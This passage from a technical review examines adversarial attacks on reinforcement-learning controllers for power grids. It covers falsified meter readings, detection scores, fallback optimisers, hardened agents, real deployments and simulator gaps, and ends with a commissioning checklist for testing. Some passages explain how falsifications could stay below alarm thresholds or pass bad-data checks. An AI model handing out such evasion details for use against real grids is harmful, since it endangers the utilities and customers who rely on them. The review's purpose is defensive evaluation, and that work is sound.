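| Nearest neighbours | 97.6% | 6.0% |

The last two rows show standard statistical methods that measure how far a day lies from the training data. They flag almost as few normal days as the new score, and the differences are much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The new score is better at ranking days by how much reward the agent loses, with a rank correlation of 0.61, while the standard methods had slightly negative correlations.

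A false-alarm rate of 5.8% means about 21 days would be wrongly flagged in a normal year. If an attack happened on one day of the year, only about one alarm in 22 would be real. That is acceptable if an alarm just hands control to a backup, but an operator who sent staff to investigate each one would soon stop trusting the alarms.

These rates pool all kinds of unusual days, including some that are easy to spot, particularly those with very strong random noise, so they don't show how often the score detects falsified readings. The score also rose under attack on the smaller 20-kilovolt grid, but this is weak evidence because those attacks should trip such an alarm. They searched for readings that lowered the network's estimate of future reward or raised its estimate of constraint costs, which pushes the input towards situations the network rates as bad. Attacks guided by the value network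 barely harmed the walking robots in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests.

A more careful attacker would look for readings that mislead the agent but seem ordinary. In the microgrid example, an attacker reported a battery charge of 80 kWh when the battery held 40 kWh. Both values occur on normal days, so the copies would probably agree about the false situation and the score would stay too low to trigger the alarm.

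#### The backup controller

When the score passes a threshold, an optimiser takes over and calculates settings for the present hour only. Zhang set the threshold using days that had unusual demand, sunshine and prices but no falsified readings. With a threshold intended to miss 10% of the serious cases, the optimiser took over on 75.8% of the test days and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost. With one intended to miss 20%, it took over on 61.5% of the days and removed 88.0%.

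Much of the protection therefore comes from using the learned agent less. If the optimiser is needed on three quarters of days, an operator might reasonably ask what the agent adds. The test days may have been unusually difficult, in which case the share would be lower in normal service. The optimiser minimises only the current hour's cost, so it does not account for the benefit of saving battery charge for the evening.

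### Why some hardened agents do better without an attack

In both adversarial training experiments, the hardened agents did better than the undefended ones even without an attack. Pan and colleagues' hardened agent survived 864 steps instead of 738 and scored 56.3 instead of 41.2. Both of Chung and Zhang's hardened agents scored slightly better than their undefended one. Engineers usually expect robustness to reduce performance in normal operation, as it does with the weaker droop rule and Wan and colleagues' altered inputs.

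If a hardened agent beats the undefended one on accurate data, the undefended agent had not learned the task as well as it could have. The hardened agent may have benefited from practice with difficult situations, or the undefended agent may simply have needed more training or better settings.

Useful practice is the better explanation for the gain in Pan and colleagues' agent. The agents they trained further on random outages are a rough control for extra training. Without an attack, these agents survived 746 and 776 steps, hardly more than the original agent's 738, so extra rounds alone did not produce the gain. Normal operation in this simulator also includes losing lines to maintenance or hazards such as bad weather, so practice at losing important lines is also practice for normal operation. Pan and colleagues did not include an agent trained for the extra 100 rounds with no attacker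 at all, which would be the cleanest comparison.

In Chung and Zhang's experiment, the baseline looks undertrained. It broke the voltage limit 650 times in 50 days with accurate readings, while the PGD-trained agent never did, even with falsified ones, so a network of the same kind could evidently keep voltages within limits on this grid. The gain in reward is also small, at 0.38 points. If the PGD-trained agent had no violations on accurate data either, it avoided 13 a day, and these would account for the whole gain if they averaged about 0.03 p.u. beyond the limit. Chung and Zhang report no results from repeated training runs, so luck in training could account for part of the gain.

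They suggest that attacks during training improve exploration by showing the agent situations it would otherwise rarely meet. That is plausible, but it would be a general improvement in training the voltage controller, which an operator might achieve more easily by varying the load and solar profiles. It also makes the benefit against attacks hard to measure, because the comparison combines the gain from fixing a poor controller with the gain from resisting false readings.

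Li and colleagues' experiments on cooperative agents show how much ordinary tuning can matter. Changing only training settings, such as learning rates and the type of network unit, improved performance without disturbances by 52.6% on average and robustness by 34.8%, with no defence added. The same settings improved methods designed for robustness by 89.4% and 65.8% on the same two measures. These averages cover robotic hands, drones and traffic as well as voltage control, so the figures for inverters may differ. Still, a carefully tuned defence could show a gain of this size over an untuned baseline without protecting against anything.

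Chung and Zhang could separate the two effects by giving an ordinary agent as much tuning as the hardened agents received, and training it until it rarely broke the limit when given accurate readings. They could then attack both kinds of agent. Almost all of the ordinary agent's violations would come from the false readings, and the difference between its violations and those of the hardened agents would show how much the defence helped.

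## What simulated attacks show about real grids

Pan and colleagues, Chung and Zhang, and the others who attacked or hardened learned controllers did so in simulation. How much their results matter to a utility depends on how far it lets such a controller act on a real grid, and few utilities yet let one act alone.

### Where learned controllers run today

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the clearest case of a deep reinforcement learning agent connected to a live transmission grid. The team trained soft actor-critic (SAC) agents to keep voltages in range and reduce transmission losses, and installed a software prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in China. The prototype exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the control-room software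 that collects the grid's measurements. At least two of the researchers work for the utility. It is unclear from the abstract whether an operator confirms each command, and it is also unclear whether the prototype still runs in 2026. Duan's *Grid Mind* describes a similar agent and presents its strategies as support for grid operators.

Most other tools of this kind advise a person, and some involve no reinforcement learning. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists GridOptions as the first decision support tool for topology changes that transmission operators have deployed in control rooms. The Dutch operator TenneT uses it to plan the next day's congestion management. The tool shows operators several strategies with different trade-offs, and *GridOptions Tool* (2024) includes among its keywords quality-diversity optimisation, a search for many good but different solutions. *Advancing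 Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from Delft, places such tools in "assistance mode". Britain's system operator, NESO, counts 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the USA with partly developed topology tools in operation. It describes the tools as control-room support and says the technology is still at an early stage.

Chubu Electric Power Grid in Japan has used a learned voltage controller since 16 May 2023. In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*, Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026) computed the best settings for a year of historical grid data and trained AI models to reproduce them. The models now propose settings from live data to assist operators. They were trained without reinforcement learning, but this does not protect them against falsified readings, because FGSM and PGD need only a trained network, whatever method trained it.

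Between January and May 2025, the Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid turned a decision support tool called the Optimizer into an autopilot. The tool now decides how much control energy (reserve power that balances the grid) Swissgrid needs and activates it without a human step. Swissgrid calls it an AI tool, which could mean ordinary optimisation or reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning has been deployed more in power stations and buildings than in grid control. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists real deployments on four gas turbines, in the cooling systems of data centres and other buildings, and in the combustion control of four Chinese coal plants. None of these deployments controls a grid's voltage, frequency or dispatch, and the review concludes that the technology has been used only in low-risk, small-scale systems. The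 list omits the Jiangsu prototype, so it may omit other systems too.

None of these accounts reports an attack on the controller, but this is weak evidence of safety because few such controllers exist and a utility describing its own project has little reason to publicise an intrusion.

In 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust* predicted that operators would stay in charge for the foreseeable future. Slides from 2026 by AI4REALNET, an EU project developing AI assistants for critical infrastructure, still assume that humans remain accountable. In nearly all the attack experiments, however, the agent's action goes directly to the grid. Most of those results therefore describe a way of operating that utilities have so far adopted in very few places.

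### Tests with real equipment

Power hardware-in-the-loop testing is a step between simulation and a live grid. Real devices such as inverters exchange power with a grid that a computer simulates in real time. *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2023) used this method to test a reinforcement learning agent that controls a converter's reactive power. Its abstract mentions no attack.

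Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a controller that coordinates inverters, batteries and other devices on a distribution grid, though the announcement does not identify the learning method. Engineers first connected it to commercial inverters and a real-time simulator, then ran it at two sites in Lubbock, Texas, one of them a university microgrid that includes a data centre. They compared one day with the controller to one day without it. Voltage at the site is normally about 5% above nominal, and the controller brought it closer to the target.

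Sandia gives no figures for the improvement, and a comparison of two days with different weather and demand is weak evidence. It also says the system can help protect energy infrastructure against deliberate attacks, but the tests it describes did not include falsified readings. They covered rapid disturbances and late messages, which resemble some effects of an attack. Falsified readings matter because a site that normally runs at 1.05 p.u. is already at the upper limit, 5% above nominal, so an attacker would only need to make the voltage look acceptable to the controller.

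An engineer could test this on the same rig by altering the voltage readings on the link between the inverters and the controller, then measuring the true voltage at the inverters' terminals. The test would also show whether false messages arrive in time for the controller to use them, which simulations of observation attacks assume.

### What real attackers have been able to reach

Zografopoulos and colleagues name the coordinated attacks on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016 as the most notable real incidents. The intruders gained the ability to open circuit breakers, in 2015 through the operators' remote-control systems and in 2016 through malware that sent the commands. An attacker with that access does not need to mislead an agent, so the closest simulated equivalents are the experiments in which the attacker disconnects lines or rewrites commands. However, the learned adversary of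 Pan and colleagues could open only one line every four hours, a limit the real intruders did not face.

Falsified readings make more sense for an attacker who can alter data but cannot send commands, or who wants the damage to look like the operator's bad decision. Small devices at the edge of the grid are likely to offer such access. Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, study companies that run many customers' batteries and solar panels as if they were one power plant. Many of these devices are too small to be covered by the mandatory security standards for the North American bulk grid.

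### What the simulators leave out

The details that the simulations omit can make a real attack harder or easier than the simulated one. For a tool that advises transmission operators, most of them make it harder. An automatic controller on a distribution feeder has fewer of these protections.

**State estimation and bad-data detection** weaken attacks whose only limit is the size of the change, because a transmission agent would normally read the checked estimates instead of the raw meter values. Chen and colleagues write that their small changes can bypass bad-data detection, but they did not test this. The protection is weaker at the edge of the grid. Algikar and colleagues explain that the company that runs a virtual power plant often does not know the feeder's layout, so it cannot calculate whether its readings agree.

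Their substitute is a secret test signal, in which the company slightly changes the output of some devices and checks for the expected voltage response at others. If a change should move a neighbour's voltage by 0.002 p.u. but the reading stays the same, someone may have replaced the reading. However, an attacker who adds a constant 0.03 p.u. to the true reading would leave the response visible, so this check alone may miss such a simple falsification.

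**Protection relays** limit how severe an attack gets but can spread its effects. Real inverters, unlike those in the voltage simulators, disconnect when the voltage is too high, which ends the overvoltage but also removes their solar output. If an attack tripped 2 MW of solar on each of 500 feeders, the grid would lose 1,000 MW at once, and a voltage problem would become a frequency problem. Attackers can also target the relays themselves. Chen and colleagues cite a staged test by Idaho National Laboratory, reported in 2007, in which manipulated relays made a generator lose synchronism with the grid.

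Operator approval weakens attacks on slow decisions because people have time to examine the proposals. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) and *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) both describe assistants that suggest topology changes within one to three seconds and leave the choice to a person. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), German planners take about 45 minutes to do this task by hand, and Belgian operators aim for less than 30.

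Operators also reject proposed actions. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) tested an optimiser on 71 historical days with German operators, who said some actions were not worth the effort of coordinating with power plant staff. But if operators see the same false readings as the agent, they can catch only the actions that look wrong on those readings. Independent information, such as a call to the substation, adds more protection than the approval step itself.

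Operators also have limited attention. In the 2021 trust competition, agents could warn the operator when they had low confidence in their own actions, and each alarm used part of a fixed attention budget. An attacker might cause false alarms until the operator ignored them, although the competition did not test this. Operators cannot approve actions in the fastest tasks, since emergency control can require a response within 100 to 300 milliseconds, according to the review of safe reinforcement learning.

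Action limits and fallback rules reduce the harm an attack does per step, but they can also prolong it. A voltage regulator moves the voltage by about 0.006 p.u. per position. If a rule allows two positions an hour, a false reading can shift the voltage by at most 0.0125 p.u. through that regulator in the first hour. After four hours, the regulator may be eight positions from where it should be, and under the same rule it needs another four hours to return. Grid2Op's waiting periods similarly delay an agent from undoing its action when a false reading tricks it into splitting the wrong substation. A fallback controller helps only if its data come from a source the attacker hasn't altered. In Ziqi Zhang's tests, the optimiser that took over relied on the same data as the agent.

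**Communication delay** strengthens attacks on fast control. In the earlier frequency example, the frequency fell by 0.6 Hz per second, so a delay of 0.3 seconds would use up 0.18 Hz of the 0.5 Hz margin before the controller responded. Such a delay would make no practical difference to an hourly dispatch agent. Delay also hampers the attacker, who must read the true values, calculate false ones and forward them before the controller stops waiting. But where late messages are common, an operator is less likely to take one as a sign of tampering.

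Measurement noise hides moderate falsifications because operators have to set alarms above the meters' ordinary errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.005 p.u. and the alarm sounds at four times that, an attacker can shift a reading by nearly 0.02 p.u. without much risk of detection. But the same noise would mask the effect of a finely calculated change of 0.001 p.u.

Incomplete grid models affect both attackers and operators. Pan and colleagues' adversaries practised on an exact copy of the grid, which few outsiders would have. The operator's agent may also have trained on an inaccurate copy, so it meets unfamiliar conditions every day. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control* (2024) trained voltage-control agents on grids of 33, 69 and 118 buses with few measurements. With the fewest measurements, voltage violations fluctuated strongly early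 in training on the two larger grids. Adding a few current readings improved both learning and control. An agent with few readings relies more on each one, which probably makes each one more useful to an attacker.

Simulators also miss some kinds of damage. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* lists short-circuit currents and dynamic stability among the checks a new grid configuration should pass, but its method checks only the steady state because the full set would take too much computing. Grid2Op doesn't check short-circuit currents or dynamic stability either. A false reading could therefore lead an agent to a configuration that scores well in the simulator but would be unsafe on a real grid.

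The Jiangsu design includes periodic online training, so false readings could become training data and affect the agent's decisions after the attack stops. This would strengthen an attack, but the experiments on frozen agents cannot measure by how much.

### How good the experiments are

The grids in these simulations are small. Li and colleagues attacked voltage agents on up to 322 buses, one of the largest grids in this literature, while the review of safe reinforcement learning cites a model of North America's Eastern Interconnection with over 60,000. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results, because a few false meter readings should matter less among thousands, but a larger grid also has more links to guard.

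An agent may have little real choice even on a grid that looks complex. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) analyses the second-placed agent of the 2020 robustness competition. The grid allows 66,918 topology actions, but more than 97.9% of them are at one substation, and the agent's designer kept only the 208 that had most often relieved an overloaded grid in simulation. A short list like this limits what a false reading can make the agent do, so an attack on such an agent may fail because of the list rather than because the network is robust.

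A test can also be too easy to reveal a weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the GridMind experiment on a 14-bus grid and found that the agent had learned two sets of voltage set points that worked in every scenario. An attacker who made the agent swap one set for the other would do no harm, so the agent would seem robust. On a harder grid, the agent would have to use its readings, and an attacker could mislead it by changing them.

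Few experimenters repeat their training often enough. Chen and colleagues used three random seeds, and Pan and colleagues ran three trials on ten scenarios. With only three trials, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, compared with about two for a large sample. Pan and colleagues' hardened agent survived 308 ± 32 steps under random outages, which gives an interval of about 170 to 446. The hardened agent is still clearly better than the undefended one, whose interval ends at about 121. But its interval overlaps its result under the learned adversary, so it is uncertain which of the two attacks does more damage.

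Lehna and colleagues ran the competition's scenarios with 30 seeds and compared the learned agent with an improved version of the rule-based controller it had imitated. The improvements raised the rule-based controller's performance by 27%, and the two then performed about equally well, although the learned agent needed much less computing. Some attack studies did not test a conventional controller, so their results don't show whether one would do as well as the learned controller. These studies include the load-shedding and 123-bus voltage experiments, which also lacked a random baseline, and the three-area frequency experiment.

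Published code makes such gaps easier to fill. Chen and colleagues released their simulator and attacks, but complained that many details and programs in this field remain private. Lehna and colleagues turned the competition agent into an open package. It appears to be the same curriculum agent that Tjhay and colleagues later attacked. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built with grid operators, standardises the tasks and rewards and adds operators' own rules and safety constraints. Attack studies that used it could at least be compared with one another.

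### One result under three budgets

Chen and colleagues report that the PPO agent on the 6-bus grid scored −0.13 with accurate readings, −3.11 under random noise and −5.91 under attack. They describe the perturbation limit used for these scores in three ways: as a change of up to 5% in demand and renewable output, as 0.05 on normalised readings, and as a combined ($\ell_2$) change of 5%.

The difference is easier to see on a single meter. Suppose an agent has 25 readings, and one comes from a load meter that measures from 0 to 30 MW, normalised to a scale from 0 to 1, with an ordinary error of 0.5% of its range, or 0.15 MW. These numbers are illustrative, because Chen and colleagues do not relate their budget to the accuracy of any meter.

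| Meaning of the 5% | Change to a 30 MW load | Change to a 10 MW load | Multiple of meter error, at 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of each true value | 1.5 MW | 0.5 MW | 3.3 |
| 0.05 on each normalised reading | 1.5 MW | 1.5 MW | 10 |
| 0.05 combined, spread evenly over 25 readings | 0.3 MW | 0.3 MW | 2 |

Under the second meaning, the attacker reports a 10 MW load as 11.5 MW. Ordinary errors would almost never produce that reading, so the result shows what an attacker who can rewrite the data could do if no check compares the load with the flows feeding it.

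Under the third, each reading is off by only twice the meter's ordinary error. The most worrying figure would then be −3.11, the score under random noise, because worn or badly calibrated meters might cause errors of that size without any attacker. An operator would have to reject the agent even if the data links were perfectly secure. (An attacker could also spend the whole combined budget on one meter, changing it by 1.5 MW and leaving the other 24 alone.)

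The scale used to normalise voltage matters just as much. If the range runs from 0.9 to 1.1 p.u., a budget of 0.05 moves a voltage reading by 0.01. If it runs from 0 to 1.1, the same budget moves the reading by 0.055, more than half the width of the permitted band. Without knowing the scale, readers can't tell whether the agent's loss points to a serious security problem, a badly trained agent or an implausibly strong attacker.

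### What to ask for when commissioning a controller

Chen and colleagues argue that tests with false data should become part of commissioning, the trials a utility runs before it accepts new control equipment. The review of safe reinforcement learning recommends starting with low-risk pilots such as microgrids, building energy management and demand response. These are also places where an operator may have few redundant meters, so even a pilot needs the attack tests. A buyer could ask the supplier for the following:

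1. **A list of entry points.** For every reading the agent uses, it should name the device that produces it, the link that carries it and who else could alter it. The attacker in the tests should have access to those links and no others.
2. **The buyer's own grid.** The tests should use the current network model with its relays, inverter disconnection rules and communication delays. At least some of them should include the real control hardware.
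3. **Budgets in volts, megawatts and hertz.** Each should appear beside the accuracy of the meter concerned. The tests should start at ordinary meter error and increase until the controller fails, because the point of failure is more useful than the damage at one chosen size.
4. **The operator's data checks switched on.** The report should give the share of false readings that passed and the damage done by those alone.
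5. **Three controllers under the same false data.** These are the learned one, the one it would replace, and a simple rule or no action. If all three fail equally, the buyer has a data problem that a different controller won't solve.
6. **Several attackers.** They should include random errors, gradient attacks and an adversary trained from scratch against the final version, with knowledge of its defences.
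7. **Physical damage.** The report should give the deepest voltage violation, the lowest frequency, the duration of overloads, the load that customers lost and the number of single failures that the grid could no longer survive. It should also give the worst run, since an average can hide a blackout.
8. **Enough repetition.** The scenarios should include the hardest days of the year, and the supplier should retrain the agent with many seeds and report the spread.
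9. **A drill for people and fallbacks.** Operators should face false readings without warning, on the screens they normally use. The fallback controller should have to cope with the same false readings.
10. **A right to repeat the tests.** The buyer needs the test code and a log of every input the agent receives. Real grids change their layout and equipment, so the tests should run again after each such change and each retraining.

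The contract should set the pass mark before testing begins. A distribution company might require, for example, that no customer's voltage leaves the permitted range for more than ten minutes when an attacker alters any three meters by up to five times their normal error, and that the learned controller never does worse than the existing one under the same attack. A supplier could fail the first condition because the feeder itself has too little margin, but failing the second would mean the new controller had made the grid easier to attack.
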